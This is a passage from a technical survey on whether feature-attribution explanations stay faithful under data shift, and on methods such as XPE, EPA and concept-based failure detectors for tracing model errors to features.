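A larger gap also did not always come with a worse removal score. When Lim and colleagues removed the transcoder's most important directions, the score was 0.857 on newer web text and 0.975 on financial filings, where the gap was much larger. Fully closing the gap by rotating the dictionary lowered the comprehensiveness score on the false-answer prompts from 0.74 to 0.44. Their full repair method, GAE, which also refits the dictionary after rotating it, raised that score to 0.96 but left some of the gap open. The gap is therefore a useful warning that an explainer may be out of date, but it does not measure fidelity by itself.

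GAE needs only about 2,000 unlabelled examples of the network's internal numbers, and it took under three seconds on each of the two main language models. CXPlain would be harder to update because its training targets depend on the predictor's losses, which require labels from the new clinic.

An explainer can fail when new data combine familiar concepts in a new way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a small example in which the training data contain concepts 1 and 2 together, and 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Sparse autoencoders could not reconstruct the missing pair, even when training gave them the correct concepts, but sparse coding, which runs a new search for the concepts in each input, could reconstruct it. CXPlain saves time by avoiding this kind of search, so unusual combinations of symptoms would be a good place to look for its mistakes.

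### Why removal scores can rise on unfamiliar data

Chrysostomou and Aletras expected explanations to become less faithful outside the predictor's training domain. They trained a separate classifier on each of six review datasets, using the language model BERT, and tested each classifier on its own dataset and two others without retraining it. They scored five attribution methods and a random ranking by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, both rescaled so that higher is better.

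Their comprehensiveness score divides the drop in probability from masking the top-ranked words by the drop from hiding the whole text. If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.75 without the top words and to 0.55 without any words, the score is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. They averaged the scores from masking the top 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

Based on a count of the published scores, comprehensiveness was higher on unfamiliar data in 41 of 60 comparisons and lower in 17, while sufficiency rose in only 21. But the comprehensiveness of the random ranking also rose in 10 of 12 cases, although a random ranking cannot become more faithful. Once the random ranking's score is subtracted, comprehensiveness rose in 21 of the 60 comparisons and fell in 31.

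One example is the classifier trained on Yelp, a collection of business reviews. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole film reviews.

| Test data | DeepLIFT | Random ranking | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 1.33 |
| SST | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 1.24 |
| IMDB | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

Judged by its score alone, DeepLIFT's explanations seem to have improved, but its lead over the random ranking did not change and the ratio of the two scores fell. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) reports such ratios, where a value above 1 means better than chance. Ratios become unstable when the random score is close to zero. For example, scores of 0.02 and 0.01 give a ratio of 2, although they differ by only 0.01.

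Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend using an attribution method on unfamiliar data only if it beats a random ranking. DeepLIFT and attention weights failed this test when a classifier trained on reviews of musical instruments was given grocery reviews. Their comprehensiveness scores were 0.25 and 0.22, below the random ranking's 0.27. Scaled attention, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, scored 0.51.

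Lower confidence is a likely reason for the rise in random scores. A small change in the log-odds changes the probability by about p(1 − p) times as much, which shrinks as p approaches 1. For example, if masking lowers the log-odds by 2, a probability of 0.99 falls by 0.06, but a probability of 0.80 falls by 0.45. The Yelp classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 96.9 on Yelp but 86.8 on SST and 88.6 on IMDB, so it was probably less confident on those two datasets.

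### When two measures disagree

Log-odds are not a neutral scale either. Suppose masking the top-ranked words lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.90 on the old data and from 0.80 to 0.40 on the new data, while masking the same number of random words lowers it to 0.97 and 0.60, respectively.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Probability drop | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Log-odds drop | 2.40 | 1.79 |
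| Probability drop, minus random | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Log-odds drop, minus random | 1.28 | 0.81 |

The explanation gets better on one of the two measures, probability and log-odds, and worse on the other, and subtracting the random score does not show which is right. A developer who cares about decisions might prefer probability, since only the new prediction falls below 0.5, but log-odds suit a logistic regression better. It is safest to claim that an explanation got better or worse when both measures agree.

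Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, used the same six datasets and five attribution methods but summarise their results in the opposite way, saying that scores were higher on familiar data than on unfamiliar data, except for Yelp. Their training method, REGEX, makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input and trains its attention to match the words that Integrated Gradients ranks highly.

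Their scores for ordinary classifiers match those of Chrysostomou and Aletras, so only the REGEX classifiers provide new evidence, and that evidence is mixed. For REGEX classifiers trained on SST and IMDB, sufficiency fell in 19 of 20 comparisons on unfamiliar data. But comprehensiveness rose in all ten comparisons for the SST classifier, although the random ranking's score did not. For example, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness rose from 0.52 on SST to 0.61 on IMDB, while the random score fell from 0.22 to 0.19. The two studies therefore don't support a general rule that shift raises or lowers fidelity scores.

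Chrysostomou and Aletras also trained new classifiers on only the words that each method had selected. With Yelp for training and SST for testing, scaled attention had a higher comprehensiveness than plain attention (0.24 against 0.18), but the classifier trained on scaled attention's words had a lower F1 score (59.3 against 69.8). Only 4 of 36 correlations between the removal scores and the F1 scores were statistically significant, but each correlation covers just five attribution methods, too few to rule out a link. A new classifier may also rely on different words from the one being explained.

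### The best possible score also moves

A random ranking gives the score expected by chance, but not the highest score an explanation could reach. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) found that the highest possible comprehensiveness on one dataset averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. They list Chrysostomou and Aletras's paper among eleven studies whose comparisons this difference could affect.

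A predictor that relies on more features gets lower comprehensiveness scores, even when its explanations are correct. Suppose one linear model gives four features weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If every feature equals 1 and deleted features are set to zero, correct explanations have a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. A single predictor's scores could also fall if the data shift toward inputs on which it uses more features.

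Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the worst and best that any ranking could achieve:

normalised score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

A score of 0.25 becomes 0.80 if the limits are 0.05 and 0.30, but 0.27 if they are 0.05 and 0.80. Trying every order is practical only for about 12 features or fewer. For longer texts, a beam search inspired by Zhou and Shah's direct search approximates the limits by keeping only the best partial rankings at each step. If it keeps too few, it can miss the true best ranking, which makes explanations look better than they are.

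### Surrogate fidelity on different groups

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that a surrogate's overall error is an average over regions, weighted by how many inputs fall in each. In an experiment with 50 inputs near a neural network's decision boundary, the mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.1094 close to those inputs and 0.0536 over their wider neighbourhoods. If a shift brings more inputs into a region where the two disagree more, the overall error rises, even if the surrogate is exactly as accurate in each region as before.

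Burger also measures skill, which compares a surrogate with a simple reference predictor:

skill = 1 − (surrogate's squared disagreement) / (reference's squared disagreement)

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees perfectly with the network, and 0 means it is no better than the reference. With a constant reference, skill averaged 0.258 close to the inputs and 0.742 overall.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, used a measure of this kind to test a surrogate under shift. The surrogate was a linear model trained to copy a neural network that estimated California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested both models in that range and in the lowest and highest 10%. Fidelity measures how well the surrogate predicts the network's output, compared with always guessing the network's average output for that group.

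| Income group | Fidelity | Network's price error | Surrogate's price error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was the same for the highest incomes as for the middle group, but the network's error was almost twice as large, and the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did. Stable fidelity is therefore not evidence that the predictor still works.

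Eshbaugh attributes the low fidelity for the lowest incomes to the network behaving less linearly there. That may be right, but the fidelity score alone can't establish it, because the same disagreement gives a lower score when the network's outputs vary less. With a squared disagreement of 0.07, fidelity is 0.65 if the outputs have a variance of 0.20, but 0.30 if the variance is 0.10. Poorer areas might well have a narrower range of predicted prices. Reporting the squared disagreement for each group would show whether the surrogate copies the network less closely at the lowest incomes.

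### A protocol for comparing explanations across a shift

A tester can separate changes in the predictor's behaviour, the explainer's accuracy and the scale of the score by varying one thing at a time:

1. Use the same predictor throughout, and choose the replacement value, the size of the masked regions and the share to mask before looking at any results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, warns that removal tests are sensitive to such choices, including whether the test tracks the predicted class or the true one. If the replacement is an average, keep the old data's average, then repeat the test with the new one.
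2. Mask features directly and record how the predictor's output changes on old and new inputs. This shows whether the predictor responds differently, without involving a fitted explainer. Where possible, use the same input before and after the shift, such as a photograph with and without blur.
3. Refit the explainer on part of the new data and compare it with the old explainer on the rest. The difference is the cost of using an explainer that is out of date.
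4. On both datasets, grade several random rankings of the same words or regions, and search for the best possible ranking.
5. Report both probability and log-odds, and give results for separate groups of inputs as well as the average.
6. Repeat the explanations on the old data with different random seeds. Burger found that changing only how a LIME-style method sampled its inputs altered the explanations of 250 predictions, with no comparable change in how well the surrogates matched the predictor. A difference between old and new data means little if it is no larger than this ordinary variation.

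The random and best rankings can then serve as the two ends of a scale, in the same way that Burger's skill measure uses a reference. Here are some invented comprehensiveness scores:

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Old explainer | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Refitted explainer | – | 0.45 |
| Best ranking found | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The old explainer achieved 64% of the possible improvement over chance on the old data, (0.30 − 0.12)/(0.40 − 0.12), but achieves only 34% on the new data. Its score still rises from 0.30 to 0.33, so a paper that reported only this row could describe the explainer as robust. The refitted explainer achieves 63% on the new data, so the predictor is about as easy to explain as before and the old explainer is out of date.

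## Can a predicted failure be traced to the features responsible?

An error predictor can most directly explain its own estimate. Suppose the flu model's expected loss is much higher at the second clinic than at the first. If a faulty thermometer is responsible, the clinic can replace it, but if the patients are different, the hospital may need a new model. An ordinary explanation of a flu prediction doesn't identify the cause, because the model may rely most on a feature that hasn't changed.

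PRoFILE's scores come closer to identifying the features responsible, since they measure how an estimated loss changes when a feature is masked. But masking replaces the feature with a blank, and the clinic needs to compare its readings with those in the model's training data.

### Undoing the shift for some features

Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, make that comparison with a method called Explanatory Performance Estimation, or XPE. It needs labelled inputs from before the shift and unlabelled ones from after it:

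1. Pair each new input with an old one so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. Mathematicians call this kind of matching optimal transport.
2. Give each new input its partner's label.
3. Undo the shift for some features only, by replacing their new values with the partner's values.
4. Run the predictor on these mixed inputs and compute each loss with the borrowed label.
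5. Divide the total change in loss among the features with Shapley values.

Suppose a new patient's record contains a temperature and a headache score, and its old partner comes from a patient who had flu. These figures are invented:

| Values taken from the new record | Probability of flu | Loss if the patient has flu |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | 0.223 |
| Temperature only | 0.50 | 0.693 |
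| Headache only | 0.70 | 0.357 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The shift raises the loss by 1.386. The new temperature adds 0.470 if it changes before the headache score and 1.253 if it changes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.861. The new headache score adds 0.134 if it changes first and 0.916 if it changes second, which averages 0.525. The two Shapley values add up to 1.386.

Undoing the changes one at a time, the way CXPlain and PRoFILE mask features, would assign 1.253 to temperature and 0.916 to headache. These total 2.169, more than the whole rise in error, because the two changes together raise the error by more than the sum of their separate effects.

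A feature with the same value in both records gets a score of zero, even if the predictor relies on it heavily. The borrowed label avoids the class-flip problem of loss estimators because XPE still counts a confident "no flu" as an error.

This works only if the borrowed label is right. If the new patient doesn't have flu, the new readings lowered the loss by 1.386, and both scores should be negative. Decker and colleagues prove that if the loss never exceeds 1 and the shift changes the label probabilities by at most ε, the estimated average loss is wrong by at most 2ε. That condition fits a dirty camera lens, which doesn't change what is in front of the camera, better than it fits a clinic with different patients. The proof doesn't cover the unbounded cross-entropy loss used in their image experiments.

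A variant called XPPE needs no labels because it measures entropy instead of loss. In the flu example, the prediction reverses, but entropy is the same at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the total change in entropy is zero. Temperature scores +0.04 and headache scores −0.04.

### How XPE performed

For the main test, Decker and colleagues trained small networks on four image collections and damaged the test images in eight ways. They undid the damage in random groups of 64 pixels and correlated the actual change in loss with the sum of those pixels' scores. XPE had the highest correlation in 31 of the 32 combinations of collection and damage, and XPPE had the highest in the other. These are the results for a zigzag line drawn across the image and for fog:

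| | XPE, zigzag | XPPE, zigzag | XPE, fog | XPPE, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Clothing | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| Organ scans | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

XPE did worse on fog, which covers the whole picture, than on the line, which leaves most pixels unchanged. XPPE's low scores on fog may come from the same weakness as in the flu example.

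Two simpler methods did much worse. One compared ordinary Shapley attributions between partners, and the other kept only the attributions of features whose distribution had changed. None of their correlations was above 0.32, and most were close to zero. The first method was at a disadvantage because it used absolute differences, which can't show whether a change helped or hurt.

The test may also have favoured XPE. As defined, the test undoes the damage with the true original image, but the appendix describes using the estimated one, which XPE had already used to compute its scores. If so, the method and the test share their replacement values, as they often do in deletion tests of occlusion. More than 85% of the borrowed labels were correct, though, so the matching itself worked well on these images.

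In a second test, adapted from ROAR, Decker and colleagues removed the top-ranked 5% of pixels from each image, retrained the network and measured how much of the extra loss from the shift remained. With XPE's ranking, 37% remained on digits, 20% on clothing, 48% on organ scans and 96% on chest X-rays. They did not report results for a random ranking, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from choosing the right pixels.

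They also tested a speech network trained only on men's voices. As the share of women in the test recordings rose from 0% to 100%, XPE and XPPE assigned a growing share of importance to the frequencies that distinguish male from female voices. The simpler methods did not respond to the change.

The results on tabular data were much weaker. Decker and colleagues deleted 25% of the values in one column, filled the gaps with the column's average and checked whether XPE's score for that column correlated with the actual change in loss. The correlation was 0.43 in one of eight combinations of dataset and model, and at most 0.12 in the other seven. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for less than 2% of the variation, so a hospital has little reason yet to rely on XPE's scores for patient records.

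### Monitoring the attributions

Amazon's and Google's monitoring services already track feature attributions and treat a change in them as a possible sign of worse performance, according to Decker and colleagues. *Explanation Shift* develops this idea into a statistical comparison between the explanations of training data and those of new data.

Unlike monitoring the inputs, monitoring attributions doesn't raise an alarm when a feature the model ignores changes. According to the University of Stuttgart's *Unsupervised Model Monitoring through Explanation Shift*, checks on inputs or predictions alone produce too many false alarms and miss too many problems. But attributions can also change while every prediction stays correct, as in the earlier example of two features whose ranges swap. The method finds the features that the model now uses differently, but someone still has to check whether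 that difference causes errors.

Carlos Mougan's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, also takes a more direct approach to errors. A second model learns to predict the first model's uncertainty, and attributions computed for the second model show which features raise the predicted uncertainty. Because these attributions explain the second model's predictions, they can be faithful to that model even when the uncertainty poorly predicts the first model's errors.

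### Reweighting the old data

In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) estimate performance on new data without altering any input. Their method, EPA, weights each old, labelled example so that the weighted old data resemble the new data. It then estimates the error on the new data as the weighted average of the losses on the old examples.

Suppose 80 of the old clinic's 100 patients are adults with an average loss of 0.1, and 20 are children with an average loss of 0.4. The overall average is 0.16. If half the new clinic's patients are children, EPA raises each child's weight from 1% to 2.5% and lowers each adult's to 0.625%, which gives an estimated loss of 0.25. This estimate is correct only if the model does as well on the new clinic's children as it did on the old clinic's.

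With many features, EPA divides each feature and the model's output into ten bins and matches the share of examples in every bin. Many sets of weights can do this, so it chooses the one closest to equal weights, as measured by KL divergence. The solution has the form:

weight of example i ∝ exp(ξ · Φ(xᵢ))

Here Φ(xᵢ) records which bins the example falls into, and the numbers in ξ are adjusted until the shares match. Keeping the weights close to equal stops the estimate from depending on a few unusual patients.

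Amoukou and colleagues made 292 shifts by splitting three tabular datasets on one feature at a time. EPA's estimates of the error were off by an average of 0.007 to 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on how much the shift changed the model's performance. EPA detected 76.5% of the harmful shifts and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the others. One version of SEES, an earlier method, detected 79.1% of the harmful shifts but raised false alarms on 17.8% of the others.

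To explain a shift, EPA reweights the old data to match the new data on a small set of features, then checks how closely the two datasets resemble each other. It looks for the smallest set that does nearly as well as the best one. In one group of shifts, it found the feature behind the split 71% of the time, compared with 60% and 29% for the two versions of SEES.

This test has a known right answer, which is rare in research on explanations, but that answer is the cause of the shift, which may not have caused the errors. Amoukou and colleagues say the goal is to explain changes in performance, yet the search for responsible features uses neither the model's losses nor its predictions. If the new clinic differs only in its patients' hair colour, EPA should identify hair colour even if the flu model doesn't use it.

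The search also compares features one at a time, so it would miss a shift that changes only the correlations between them, like the one in PRoFILE's artificial datasets.

| | Labels required | Meaning of a high score or selection |
|---|---|---|
| XPE | Old data | The feature's new values raised the estimated loss |
| Explanation shift | None after training | The feature now contributes differently to predictions |
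| EPA | Old data, for the error estimate only | The feature accounts for the difference between the datasets |

### Failure signals inside a cancer model

Two systems from 2026 look for signs of failure in a network's internal values instead of its inputs. Both treat the directions learned by sparse autoencoders as concepts, and train another model to predict failure from those concepts.

In *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied networks that outline tumours on scans. They define a failure as an outline that overlaps too little with the correct one. Their system records 1,536 concepts at each of six layers and predicts failure from all of them using XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.

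On average, failed outlines activated fewer concepts, and more weakly. Ma and colleagues trained the system on one collection of prostate scans and tested it on another, where its AUROC was 73.6%. AUROC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen failure a higher score than a randomly chosen success, so 50% is chance. Four methods based on the network's confidence had AUROCs between 48.0% and 53.1%.

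The internal concepts contain useful information, but the comparison doesn't show that the outputs lack it, because the concept detector learned from labelled failures and the confidence methods had no training. Comparing the detector with a classifier trained on output statistics would be fairer. At the threshold that catches 95% of cases, the concept detector's false-positive rate was 64.4%, so a hospital would have to review many good outlines.

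XGBoost also gives each concept an importance score, and the top three concepts relate to tumours. These scores describe the classifier as a whole, so they don't explain why it flagged a particular patient. Two radiologists agreed with all the concept labels they saw, which is evidence that the names are accurate but doesn't validate the importance scores. Ma and colleagues also made the outlines more accurate by removing suspicious patches. They chose the patches using the failure detector's predictions, not the importance ranking, so this tests only the detector. They acknowledge that their method finds concepts that occur with failures but doesn't identify which ones cause them.

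### Failure signals inside a robot's controller

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, studied robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their system, MIND, predicts whether an attempt at a task is going wrong. It names concepts such as "gripper closing next" or "bowl grasped" using a fixed rule, and keeps a name only if it still fits on new attempts.

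For each concept, MIND records whether it is active, how often it has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. A linear model combines these numbers into an alarm score, so the contribution of each number is easy to calculate:

contribution = weight × (current value − average value in successful attempts)

Suppose "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is normally active 60% of the time at this stage, but has not been active. It contributes −3 × (0 − 0.6), or +1.8, to the alarm score. The contributions of all features add up exactly to the difference between the current score and the average score in successful attempts.

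MIND detected failures well in simulation. With the OpenVLA policy, its AUROC was 1.00, 0.89 and 0.92 on three groups of tasks, about the same as for a monitor that used all the internal values without naming them. With the π0.5 policy, its AUROC was 0.991, and it caught 99% of failures with false alarms on 3% of successful attempts. But the monitor for π0.5 was a decision tree, so the exact linear formula doesn't apply to it. On a physical robot, the main monitor's AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.60, with so few attempts that chance could explain both.

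Ahmed and colleagues tested the explanations more thoroughly than Ma and colleagues did. They retrained the monitor on 20 resampled datasets, and the concept that contributed most to an alarm usually stayed among the top three. They also forced individual concepts to high values while OpenVLA controlled a simulated arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the arm then moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, compared with at most 25% before the change.

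On π0.5, however, forcing the concept for one direction made the arm move the opposite way. A concept's name can therefore predict a movement accurately without showing how the policy produces it. The experiments also don't show that the concepts behind an alarm caused the failure, because they measured how concepts affect movement.

The best evidence on causes comes from the written diagnoses. A language model used MIND's record to name the type of failure, and the simulator could check its answer. The model was right for 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, about as often as a simple rule applied to the same record. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the limited set of concepts. Timing may also matter, because the alarm typically came 17 to 28 steps after the attempt had gone wrong, when a missing grasp could be a consequence of the original mistake.

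### What a deletion test should measure

A standard deletion test tracks the predicted class's probability. This is the wrong target for explaining an error, because lowering that probability is an improvement if the prediction is wrong. A better test would restore the top-ranked features to their state before the shift and measure how fast the loss falls.

In the flu example, restoring temperature first lowers the loss from 1.609 to 0.357 and then to 0.223. Restoring headache first lowers it to 0.693 and then to 0.223. The areas under the two loss curves are 0.64 and 0.80, so restoring temperature first is better. A random order would average 0.72.

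A tester could measure either the predicted loss or the true loss. If the predicted loss falls, the explanation is faithful to the error predictor. If the true loss falls as well, the features it identifies also contributed to the error. A large difference between the two would suggest that the error predictor is at fault, even if its explanation is faithful. A hospital could measure the true loss later, once it has the diagnoses.

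Testing an explanation of MIND's linear alarm against the predicted score would be pointless, because resetting a concept to its normal value always lowers the score by exactly that concept's contribution. A useful test would reset the top-ranked concepts while the robot is working and count how many more attempts succeed than when the same number of random concepts are reset. The resets would need to use ordinary values, because extreme ones can cause failures themselves. Ahmed and colleagues forced concepts to 1.5 times their highest recorded value, and on π0.5 one such change lowered the success rate from 100% to zero.

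The cancer system would allow a similar test. A researcher could set the top-ranked concepts in a failed scan to their usual level in successful scans and rebuild the layer's values with the autoencoder. The researcher could then check whether the new outline overlaps better with the correct one.

### Unnatural inputs from undoing a shift

Undoing a shift creates fewer unrealistic inputs than masking does, because the input is the real new record before any feature is restored and the real old record once all of them are.

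The mixtures in between can still be unnatural. If the new record belongs to a child and its partner to an adult, restoring only the weight combines a child's height with an adult's weight. The flu model might respond to that combination, and XPE would then attribute to weight an error that the mixing caused. Shapley values make this more likely than restoring one feature at a time, because they use many mixtures. Decker and colleagues used 3,000 samples for each explanation.

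The kind of damage also affects how natural the mixtures look. Half of a zigzag line on a clean digit looks like a shorter line, but fog on scattered pixels doesn't look like a foggy picture or a clear one. Restoring related features together, such as height and weight or neighbouring pixels, should help, but the explanation then can't distinguish between features in the same group.

EPA avoids the problem because it changes only how much each real record counts, but it can't show what a feature did to one patient's prediction. A hospital could use EPA to estimate whether the flu model's error has risen, then use XPE on the patients with the highest estimated loss. It could then check a sample of the results against later diagnoses.
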